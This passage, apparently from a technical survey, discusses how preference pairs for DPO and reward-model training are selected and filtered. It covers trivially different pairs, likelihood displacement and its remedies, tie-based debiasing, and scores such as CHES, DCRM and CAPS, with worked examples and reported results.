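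Human judgements give the reply some support. Lu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 pairs and had 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or incorrect.

| Training | Reading comprehension | Logical reasoning | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 81.3 | 69.5 | 59.1 |
| DPO | 85.3 | 73.3 | 57.4 |
| SamPO | 87.5 | 83.6 | 63.6 |

SamPO's answers were acceptable more often in all three areas, including reasoning, where missing steps should matter most. But Lu and colleagues don't report answer lengths for this experiment, so SamPO may not have shortened the answers. The "acceptable" rating also covers both thorough answers and barely sufficient ones.

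IFEval is another partial check, since some of its instructions set a minimum length. Tülu-2-13B scored higher with R-DPO (45.8) than with DPO (43.2), but Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 46.8 with R-DPO, lower than with DPO (51.8) or before either training (49.4). The same length penalty can therefore help one model follow instructions and hinder another.

A more direct test would use two sets of new prompts, one that calls for brief answers and one that calls for long ones, such as proofs, safety instructions or comparisons of several options. A builder would write a checklist of required content for each prompt, then record each answer's length and the share of the checklist it covers. Good length control should shorten the answers in the brief set and leave coverage unchanged in both sets. If coverage falls in the long set, the training has removed content that users needed.

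## Pairs that differ only trivially

Some pairs differ only in incidental ways, such as a misspelling or a change of wording, though most pairs that differ in length also differ in content. The number of characters changed is a poor guide to whether a difference is trivial.

| Question | The two responses | Characters changed | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Sydney" and "Sidney" | One | None, since both are wrong |
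| What dose should this patient take? | "5 mg" and "50 mg" | One | One is right, the other a tenfold overdose |
| What is the capital of Australia? | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." and "Australia's capital city is Canberra." | Most | None, since both are right |

A difference between two responses is trivial if it is irrelevant to the property the pair is meant to teach. The same pair can therefore be trivial for one purpose and useful for another. For example, preferring "Sydney" over "Sidney" is reasonable for teaching spelling, but it can't teach geography.

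### What a spelling pair teaches

Suppose a dataset meant to teach correct facts includes a question about Australia's capital, and a judge prefers the answer "Sydney" to "Sidney". Both answers are wrong, so the label can reward only the spelling. Training makes "Sydney" more likely relative to "Sidney", but nothing in the pair favours "Canberra". If the dataset contains many such pairs, the model can learn a spurious preference for tidy text. Most users want correct spelling anyway, so this does harm mainly when spelling and substance conflict, for example if a reward model scores "Sydney" above the misspelled but correct "Canbera".

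No published study appears to have trained a model on pairs that differ only in typos, so the size of this effect is unknown. The closest evidence is the bold-heading experiment, in which a difference of one heading greatly changed a model's answers.

*reWordBench* (2025) tested trained reward models on inputs altered in ways that kept the meaning, or at least the correct ranking. Even minor changes greatly reduced the accuracy of leading models, sometimes to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the loss of accuracy by about half on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category and also helped with other kinds of change. These results cover many kinds of alteration, so they don't show how much typos alone reduce accuracy.

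*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) isolated the effect of spelling by adding errors to written responses and scoring them with an automated system based on a language model. Average scores barely moved until about 30% of the characters were wrong, when most words contain a mistake. Rewriting the responses for different reading levels also had a negligible effect (0.11 on Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size). But the system was not a reward model trained on preference pairs, so the finding shows only that a model can learn to ignore spelling.

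Reward models can also give different scores to equally correct answers. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" and rated "Rome" highest, above "It is Rome". A preference pair labeled from those scores would teach brevity, even if it was meant to teach correctness. The model also gave "Rome, GA" a lower score, which is justified because the addition changes the answer to a city in the US state of Georgia.

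### How a chosen answer loses probability

Pairs of nearly identical responses can also cause likelihood displacement, even when the difference is real. Suppose the chosen response is "Take 5 mg twice daily", the rejected one is "Take 50 mg twice daily", and each word or number is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability in each response | Effect of a DPO step |
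|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | Identical | None, because the two terms cancel |
| 5 | 50 | 60% and 30% | Raises "5" and lowers "50" |
| mg | mg | 90% after "5", 80% after "50" | Depends on how separately the model treats the two contexts |
| twice | twice | 90% and 80% | The same as for "mg" |
| daily | daily | 90% and 80% | The same as for "mg" |

The DPO loss favors a higher probability for "mg" after "Take 5" and a lower one after "Take 50". The model represents these contexts almost identically, so an update for one largely carries over to the other. The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, which gives an upward push of 0.10 in the chosen response and a downward push of 0.20 in the rejected one. The net push is downward because the model already assigned "mg" a higher probability after the correct number, so "mg" becomes less likely after both numbers. If the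 probability had been lower after the correct number than after the wrong one, the net push would have been upward.

If updates carry over completely and all the alternatives to "mg" count as one token, a training step that raises the log-probability of "5" by 0.07 lowers that of "mg" by 0.002. With more than 35 such tokens after the number, the combined drops exceed the gain, so the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely even though the model has learned to prefer the right dose.

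Pal and colleagues described this failure in 2024, in the paper that introduced the Smaug models. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, summarise the finding: when few edits separate the two responses, DPO widens the gap between their probabilities while lowering both. The Smaug paper's remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, give the loss as

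$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(m - \lambda \max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)\right)\right],$$

where $m$ is the ordinary implicit reward margin and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take the example from the first section, in which the chosen response's log-ratio falls by 1 and the rejected response's by 6. With the Bielik settings, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$, the margin is 0.25 and the DPO loss is 0.58, which is lower than the 0.69 at the start of training. The penalty turns 0.25 into −2.25 and raises the loss to 2.35, so this way of separating the responses no longer pays.

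Ociepa and colleagues used DPO-Positive to train a Polish language model on about 72,000 pairs. They also discarded every pair whose scores differed by less than 2 points out of 10, so they did not rely on the loss alone to handle close pairs.

### When preferring "No" to "Never" teaches "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found displacement in pairs of one-word answers, so a long shared ending is not its only cause. They used prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model to give the chosen word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

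| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes" and "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
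| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and variants of "Sure" |

The largest fall in the table came from a pair of opposites, Yes over No, so similar words don't always lose more probability than opposites. That fall was harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. When the two words are similar, the lost probability can go to a word with the opposite meaning.

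The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and each token in its vocabulary has a vector of its own, the unembedding. A token's score is the inner product of the two. For a pair of one-token answers, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector has just two numbers, for agreement and emphasis:

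| Token | Vector | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never | (−1.5, 1) | −1.75 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1). A step in this direction reduces emphasis, as intended, but it also moves toward agreement, because "Never" was the stronger form of disagreement. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", which is all the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. The example leaves out the changes that training makes to the tokens' own vectors.

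For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, the researchers trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different points in the CHES ranking. For every model, training on the lowest-scoring sets raised the chosen responses' probability, and the change became worse as the scores increased. Ranking the pairs by edit distance did not predict these changes. That result conflicts with the Smaug explanation less than it seems to, because UltraFeedback's responses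 come from different models and few of its pairs are near-copies.

The score also depends on length, because the inner product of almost any two hidden embeddings is positive. A longer rejected response adds more positive terms to $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle$, so high-scoring pairs often have a short chosen response. This could be another reason training on short chosen responses did so much damage in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

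The most serious result comes from safety training, where preference pairs built solely to increase refusals reduced them instead. Razin and colleagues took prompts that a model should refuse, sampled two answers to each from the model itself, and preferred refusals to answers that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, they used the PairRM model to choose the preferred answer. The starting models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

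Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall, but raised refusals less. Filtering worked when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals dropped again when they kept more. Their main comparison did not include a run on a random 5% of the data, so part of the benefit may come from training on less data.

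The high-scoring pairs tended to contain two refusals or two compliant answers, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. A builder can find such pairs without computing embeddings by checking whether the two responses differ in what they do. That check would probably give much of the score's benefit, at least for a property as clear-cut as refusal.

### Later explanations and remedies

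Work since 2025 has proposed causes of displacement beyond the single pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair changes the probability of related responses in others, and suggests that this can lower a chosen response's probability. If so, displacement can occur even in a pair whose two responses are quite different. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the implicit reward, which does not properly account for responses outside the data, and proposes an extra loss term that acts mainly on improbable tokens.

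Another approach replaces the KL penalty used to derive DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) considers penalties of the form $f(t)$, where $t$ is the model's probability for a response divided by the reference model's. It proves that a loss can resist displacement only if $f$ is lowest at some $t$ of 1 or more, though meeting this condition does not guarantee resistance. DPO fails the condition because its penalty, $f(t) = t\log t$, is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where the response has lost nearly two thirds of its probability. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks, though the main tests used one dataset and one model.

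*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps pairs that are too similar for DPO but uses them only as comparisons to help choose the update direction. Pang and colleagues report that MixDPO, which moves pairs with narrow quality gaps to SFT, beat both DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term when they trained LLaMA-3-8B on UltraFeedback. However, responses with similar scores can be worded very differently, so a narrow quality gap does not always mean the pair is nearly identical.

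### Small edits that repair a real fault

Similarity can also be useful, because a pair that differs only in a fault and its correction leaves a model little else to learn, as in the Canberra example at the start. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built 32,000 pairs this way, using a method they call contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo revised the answer while keeping most of it, and the revision became the chosen response. In one pair, Llama miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table of five as two, and the revision corrected this to three.

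They compared these pairs with three other sets for the same prompts. One paired two of Llama's own answers, ranked by a judge. Another used existing answers from UltraFeedback, where models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the chosen responses. The last put a fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer over Llama's, so the same strong model wrote the chosen response as in CLAIR but without copying Llama's text. They trained with DPO and with a loss of their own, APO-zero:

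$$-\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This loss has separate terms for the two responses, so it falls only if the chosen response becomes more likely or the rejected one less likely. A large drop in the rejected response's likelihood can't make up for a drop in the chosen one's as easily as in DPO. The table gives the change in points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45.

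| Pairs | DPO, best of 18 checkpoints | DPO, mean | APO-zero, best of 18 checkpoints | APO-zero, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| Llama's own answers, judged | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Existing UltraFeedback answers, judged | +1.10 | −0.74 | +0.80 | −1.99 |
| Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer over Llama's | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 |

With APO-zero, revised answers helped and fresh answers from the same strong model hurt, which is good evidence for keeping the rest of the response constant. But with plain DPO, the revisions barely helped on these questions, which fits the displacement account. The difference between the losses was much smaller on a newer set of questions, where the best gains were 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with APO-zero. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by test score also inflates every method's results, so the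 means are more reliable.

CLAIR shows the value of targeted revisions more than of tiny ones, since its revisions were "minimal" only in a relative sense. The average revision changed 1,108 characters, compared with 1,258 between two of Llama's own answers. GPT-4 Turbo was told to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, and its restaurant revision also added a remark about Paris as a "culinary capital". Answers grew by about 520 characters after training with APO-zero and 966 with DPO.

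Much smaller corrections can also work. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to obey instructions about its reasoning, such as which language to reason in. An editor found the first point where the reasoning broke the instruction and replaced just enough text to fix it, fewer than two tokens on average. The model then continued from the correction, and the process repeated until the text complied. Training only on the corrected tokens raised compliance from 13% to 87%, or to 97% when the edits were updated to target the model's current mistakes. SFT on the same full texts reached only 40%.

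Training raised the probability of each correction without penalizing the original text, so these were not preference pairs. The researchers leave a comparison with DPO to later work. A two-token correction can therefore have a strong effect on a model, but this experiment gives no evidence that DPO would produce that effect safely.

A filter should therefore select pairs by substance rather than edit distance. A minimum edit distance would delete the dosage pair and keep the two paraphrases about Canberra. A better rule requires the judge to name a fault in the rejected response that bears on the intended property, and to confirm that the chosen response lacks it. Edit distance is still useful after that check for finding pairs whose responses differ by only a few tokens. For those pairs, the builder has reason to use a loss that keeps the chosen response's probability from falling, and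 to track that probability during training.

### Three uses for a pair with no real difference

If the judge can't name a relevant fault, the builder can drop the pair, label it a tie, or use it as material for a new pair.

| Option | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Any trivial pair | The model keeps biases it has already learned |
| Label it a tie | Two equally good paraphrases | The responses may differ in a way the judge missed |
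| Build a contrast | "Sydney" and "Sidney", by replacing one of them with "Canberra" | The rewrite may add new incidental differences |

Dropping the pair takes the least work and is the natural choice when the judge's preference is little better than chance. Houliston and colleagues show that DPO can make large updates on such pairs if training on other data happens to make the model rank the two responses in the wrong order. They propose shrinking the updates for pairs with uncertain labels, which outperformed ordinary DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium, a small model, on Anthropic's dialogues.

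A tie can do something that dropping can't, which is to remove a preference the model already has. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues define a tie as two responses that are equal in every feature that affects quality but differ in incidental ones. They make ties by taking a chosen response and changing its incidental features, for example its length, while keeping the substance. The training data then presents each response as the winner equally often. With $m$ as the margin between the two, the average loss is

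$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model is indifferent. The push toward indifference is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. It is 0 when the model has no preference, 0.10 at a margin of 0.2, and 0.76 at a margin of 2. A tie between "Canberra" and "Canbera" therefore teaches nothing to a model that already ignores spelling in this case.

Because ties differ so much in their effect, Moya and colleagues ask which ones to use when a builder can include only a few. They measure the model's reliance on incidental features as the average squared contribution of those features to the margin. For each tie, they estimate how much adding it with a small weight would reduce this reliance. The estimate is the strength of the tie's push on the model multiplied by an alignment factor, which indicates whether the push still opposes the unwanted preference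 after the model has readjusted everything else. If it doesn't, adding the tie can increase the reliance.

When changes are small, the effects of different ties add up, so the best set of a given size is the ties with the largest estimated effects. Its advantage over a random set of the same size is the number of ties times the difference between the two sets' average effects. The estimates become less reliable for larger changes, because the effects of ties that target the same bias overlap.

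Computing the alignment factor requires knowing the incidental features and the curvature of the loss, which takes a lot of computation to estimate for a neural network. A simpler rule ranks ties by the absolute size of their margins, which requires only running the trained model and the reference model on each response. Moya and colleagues prove that no other rule based on margins alone does better on average if the incidental differences are normally distributed with the same pattern of variation as in the original data. Under that assumption, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 2 should help about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2.

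For language models, a held-out set of ties replaces the list of incidental features, and the average squared margin on those ties measures the model's reliance on such features. In simple models, neural networks and language models, both selection rules reduced this reliance about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

Ranking ties by margin can prioritize labeling errors. If a builder mislabels "5 mg" and "50 mg" as a tie, a well-trained model will give the pair a large margin because it can distinguish the right dose from the wrong one. The pair would be among the first selected, and training would then teach the model to be indifferent between the two doses. The ties with the largest margins are therefore most worth checking by hand.

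### Contrasts and ties together

Moya and colleagues' method of making ties requires the builder to know which incidental features to change. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) with Crome, a method for training reward models. They assume that an answer's quality depends on a few causal attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and that all its other features, known or unknown, are incidental.

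A strong language model first lists the causal attributes for the task. It then rewrites existing answers, changing one attribute at a time and as little else as possible. If it makes a good answer less accurate, the original is chosen and the damaged version is rejected. If it improves a weak answer, the improved version is chosen. These pairs teach the reward model to respond to each attribute separately.

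A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the original and rewritten answers can differ in incidental ways too. To counter this, the researchers take two answers from the original or rewritten pairs, attach them to an unrelated question, and label them a tie. Suppose a clear proof and a muddled proof about odd numbers both appear under "What is the capital of Australia?" Neither answers the question, so their difference in quality no longer matters, but they still differ in length and format. Training the reward model to give each a 50% chance of winning discourages it from basing its scores on those features.

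Before training, Srivastava and colleagues discard the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles confidently and correctly, and add the rest to the original preference data. Moya and colleagues similarly select ties with large margins.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose by as much as 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The paper gives two figures for the largest average gain, 5.4% and 4.5%. Crome was also more robust than other reward models on *reWordBench*, and it chose better answers from sets of candidates generated by a language model. These gains come from the contrasts and the ties together. They also depend on the strong model's list of attributes, because an attribute missing from the list gets no contrasts, and the ties may train the reward model to ignore it.

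### A filter on 9.6 million pairs

Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, had to separate meaningful differences from trivial ones without reading the pairs. They wanted to teach models to call software tools, which means writing a function's name and the values it needs. They used successful calls from an existing dataset as the chosen responses and had six small models attempt the same step to produce the rejected ones. Small models make many natural mistakes, but they also often get the call right, and then the rejected response contains no mistake to learn from.

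A program compared each attempt with the reference call and scored it from 0 to 1 on its format, function names and values. The filter then removed pairs for one or more of the following reasons.

| Reason for removal | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The measures found no difference from the reference call | 2,795,897 |
| The reference call contained a text value of more than 30 words | 1,652,192 |
| The rejected call was correct for a later step | 81,318 |
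| The pair duplicated one in another part of the dataset | 661,861 |

Filtering kept 4,515,503 of the 9,648,704 candidate pairs. More than half of the removed pairs, or 29% of all candidates, were removed because the program could not distinguish the rejected call from the reference. The rule about long text values deals with the opposite problem. Because the program compares text, it would have marked a good email as a mistake if its wording differed from the reference.

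The filter kept some pairs that differ very little. In one pair, a request for the price of Bitcoin gives the currency as "usd" in the chosen call and "USD" in the rejected one, which scored 0.79. The two look equivalent to a reader, but a case-sensitive tool would reject the second. In another pair, a weather tool has reported that it doesn't recognise "Lisbon". The chosen call tries "Lisboa", while the rejected one repeats "Lisbon". A filter based on edit distance would probably have removed both pairs.

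Still, the score measures agreement with the reference, not whether the call works. If the Bitcoin tool accepts "USD", training on the pair penalises a valid answer and teaches the model only to prefer lower case. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining pairs may contain valid alternatives or errors in the reference. Running both calls would settle many of these cases.

Training on the filtered pairs gave mixed results. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter model Granite-4.1-3B on four separate samples of up to 50,000 pairs, with a loss that combined DPO and SFT. Overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, averaged 37.0%, compared with 36.0% after training on an earlier tool-calling dataset and 37.8% for the model before training on either dataset. Accuracy on requests contributed by real users rose from 76.5% to 77.6%.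 The researchers do not report a run without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

The trained models also became worse at recognising when no tool was needed, with accuracy on those cases falling from 76.0% to an average of 67.5%. Every chosen response in the dataset is a tool call, while some rejected responses contain no call. The filter checked each pair for a difference worth learning, but it could not detect that the dataset as a whole rewarded calling a tool.

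## Selecting pairs by several criteria at once

Builders usually want to apply several criteria, because a filter that checks only one can miss a fault in another, but the criteria often conflict. Suppose a builder samples five answers to a prompt to make one pair. The best and worst answers have the widest quality gap, but they are usually also the least alike, so they differ in many incidental ways. Requiring similar lengths removes one of those differences but also discards many pairs with wide quality gaps, since a bad answer is often bad because it leaves something out.

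Applying each criterion as a separate filter also discards data quickly. Three independent filters that each keep half of the pairs leave an eighth, and filters that conflict leave even less. Some researchers therefore combine the criteria into one score, so that a pair's strength on one criterion can offset its weakness on another.

### Dividing the quality gap by the distance

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score called the distance-calibrated reward margin:

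$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward-model score minus the rejected one's. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. The numerator stands for the differences the pair is meant to teach, and the denominator stands for all the differences between the two responses.

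In practice the formula is close to the reward margin divided by the edit distance. The reward model in these experiments gives average margins of about 0.01 to 0.04, and in that range $\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5$ is almost exactly a quarter of the margin. Average edit distances in the main experiments were 2 to 13 times the average differences in log-probability.

To test the score, Huang and Goyal built three types of dataset from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, both responses come from the same model, and a reward model picks the best and worst of five. In the second, the two responses come from different models, and the reward model labels the pair. The third uses the same responses as the second but always labels the stronger model's response as chosen. The table shows the results of DPO with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, so the win rates are not comparable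 with those from studies that used GPT-4 Turbo.

| Source of responses | Label | Average DCRM, × 100,000 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 12.6 |
| The model being trained | Reward model | 4.54 | 22.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 2.87 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 1.59 | 15.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | Reward model | 1.13 | 14.1 |
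| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | Gemma always chosen | 0.43 | 13.3 |

Across all the trained models, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval 2, 0.49 with the gain on Arena-Hard, and 0.20 with the gain on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval 2 correlation accounts for about a third of the variation in gains, and the difference in log-probability alone correlates almost as strongly (−0.55). The best datasets also contained the trained model's own responses, so part of the correlation may reflect the benefit of on-policy data.

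Choosing different pairs from the same pool of responses is a better test. Huang and Goyal sampled five responses per prompt from each source and compared the pair with the widest reward margin to the pair with the highest DCRM. Each cell in the table shows the length-controlled win rate for the widest-margin pairs, followed by the rate for the highest-DCRM pairs.

| Source of responses | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT |
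|---|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 22.4, 22.4 | 22.8, 24.8 | 27.0, 28.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5, 17.4 | 19.4, 21.7 | 23.0, 26.7 |
| Two different models | 16.2, 16.8 | 21.7, 24.5 | 24.4, 26.1 |

DCRM improved the win rate in eight of the nine cases, and by 1.8 points on average across all nine. With LLaMA-3.2-1B's own answers, for example, its pairs had a 15% smaller reward margin but 24% less total distance. It made no difference with LLaMA-2's own answers. Huang and Goyal suspect that these were already so similar that the pair with the largest margin was close to ideal.

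### Why the score needs a minimum margin

DCRM is a ratio, so it can be large just because its denominator is small. A typical pair with a reward margin of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 100 has a DCRM of about $0.0075/501$, or 0.000015. A pair of near-duplicates with a margin of 0.002 and distances of 1 and 2 has a DCRM of $0.0005/4$, or 0.000125. That is about eight times as high, even though the near-duplicates' margin is so small that it could easily be an error.

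Pairs of almost identical answers did not dominate the selection in Huang and Goyal's experiments, where the average margin fell only moderately after reselection. Five long answers to one prompt rarely include two that are almost identical. The risk of selecting such pairs is greater for short answers, because edit distance is measured in tokens and two one-line answers can never be far apart. It is also greater when a dataset builder ranks pairs across the whole dataset instead of within each prompt.

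When the researchers ignored the margin and chose the two most similar responses, LLaMA-2's win rate fell from 22.4% to 14.8%, little better than before training. To keep closeness from dominating, a builder who uses DCRM should first remove pairs whose margin is too small to trust, then rank the rest. A pair of near-duplicates can stay if the rejected response has a verified fault.

The formula also leaves out the quality of the chosen response, so a pair with a poor answer and a worse one can score as high as a pair with a very good answer and a good one. It cannot detect a mean bias either, such as chosen responses using more emojis than rejected ones across a dataset.

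### When the stronger model always wins

The bottom row of the first table shows that labelling Gemma's answer as chosen in every pair mostly made LLaMA-2 worse. Its length-controlled win rate rose slightly, but its raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, its Arena-Hard score from 8.9 to 6.7, and its GSM8K accuracy from 23.3% to 18.6%. This seems to contradict the earlier result from Geng and colleagues, who always chose the answer from the larger of two Qwen models and matched the results of much more expensive data.

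One explanation is style. Two models from the same family were probably trained on similar data, so they write similarly and differ mainly in how well they do the task. Gemma and Mistral come from different companies and write in different styles. If Gemma's response is always the preferred one, any trait that sets its writing apart predicts the label perfectly, and the model being trained can keep lowering the DPO loss by exaggerating that trait.

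Huang and Goyal found clear signs of this. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in LLaMA-2's answers after training, five were parts of emojis and most of the others were formatting marks, such as the asterisks used for bold text and bullet points. Many of the same tokens were more common in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. The reward model scored Gemma's answer higher in only about 70% of the pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues' rule agreed with GPT-4o 80.5% of the time. The disagreements were not all near-ties. The published averages imply that when Mistral's answer scored higher, the margin was about 0.017 on average, compared with 0.022 when Gemma's did.

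Relabeling the same pairs with the reward model gave better results, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. The new labels correct some errors, but they also weaken the push toward Gemma's style by reducing the share of pairs in which that style is preferred from 100% to about 70%.

In a smaller but more informative experiment, Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2 to prefer human-written solutions to GSM8K maths problems over its own. The human solutions are correct, apart from any mistakes in the dataset, so the labels should almost never rank a wrong answer above a right one. Accuracy still fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to repeat sentences and write meaningless calculations full of digits, which were also more common in the human solutions. Wrong labels can hardly explain the fall, though likelihood displacement or five passes over the data may have contributed.

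Style therefore plausibly explains much of the disagreement between the two studies, but this is not established, because they also used different starting models, losses and benchmarks. To isolate style, one could train the same model separately on two datasets with equal quality gaps, one pairing a strong Qwen model with a weak Qwen model and the other pairing the strong Qwen model with an equally weak Llama model. Until there is such evidence, fixed labels are safer when both responses come from the same model family. When the responses come from different families, a builder can judge each pair separately and count which tokens are more common in the chosen responses before training.

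### Building pairs around a stated criterion

DCRM treats a reward model's score as the intended difference, but that score mixes many qualities. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPS, a method that starts from one written criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter, and several models between them write 20 responses to each prompt. Two judges then score every response from 1 to 10. One scores how well the response meets the criterion, and the other scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each judge scores a response three times, and CAPS uses the median.

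A filter called the Empirical Activation Test first checks whether the criterion matters for the prompt at all. It puts responses with a criterion score above 7 in one group and those below 7 in another, and compares their overall scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar s_B^{\,+} - \bar s_B^{\,-}}{s_p}.$$

Here $\bar s_B^{\,+}$ and $\bar s_B^{\,-}$ are the average overall scores of the responses that meet the criterion and those that don't, and $s_p$ is the typical spread of scores within a group. CAPS keeps the prompt if $d$ is between 0.5 and 2. A lower value suggests that the criterion makes little difference, such as requiring legal sources in a poem. A higher value suggests that the distinction is trivial, such as whether the answer is in the right language.

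The other filter checks individual pairs. Let $\Delta_A$ be the gap between the two responses on the criterion and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall quality. The attribution ratio is

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)},$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the overall gap is much wider than the criterion gap, something other than the criterion probably explains much of it, so CAPS drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6. It also requires an overall gap between 1 and 5 and a chosen response with an overall score of at least 6. It ranks the remaining pairs by $\mathrm{AR} \times \Delta_B$ and keeps up to five per prompt.

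That ranking score has a simpler form. Multiplying the two gaps and dividing by the larger one leaves the smaller one:

$$\mathrm{AR} \times \Delta_B = \frac{\Delta_A\,\Delta_B}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)} = \min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B).$$

| Criterion gap | Overall gap | Attribution ratio | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A pair with gaps of 3 and 5 therefore outranks one with gaps of 4 and 2, even though the criterion explains less of its overall gap. It also ties with a pair whose gaps are both 3. The ranking does not penalise an overall gap for being wider than the criterion gap, so only the cut-off at 0.6 protects against other differences. (The pair with gaps of 3 and 5 is exactly at that cut-off, and the tiny constant would technically exclude it, but a pair with gaps of 3 and 4 has the same ranking score and passes.)

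The last row comes from a medical example. A patient worried about muscle damage needs a drug to lower her triglycerides, and the criterion requires the answer to be omega-3 fatty acids. The rejected response fluently recommends fenofibrate, which can damage muscle. The judge with the criterion gave it 1 out of 10, while the judge without it gave 6. The response is a hard negative with an identified error, but the ranking score is only 2 because the judge without the criterion missed the error.

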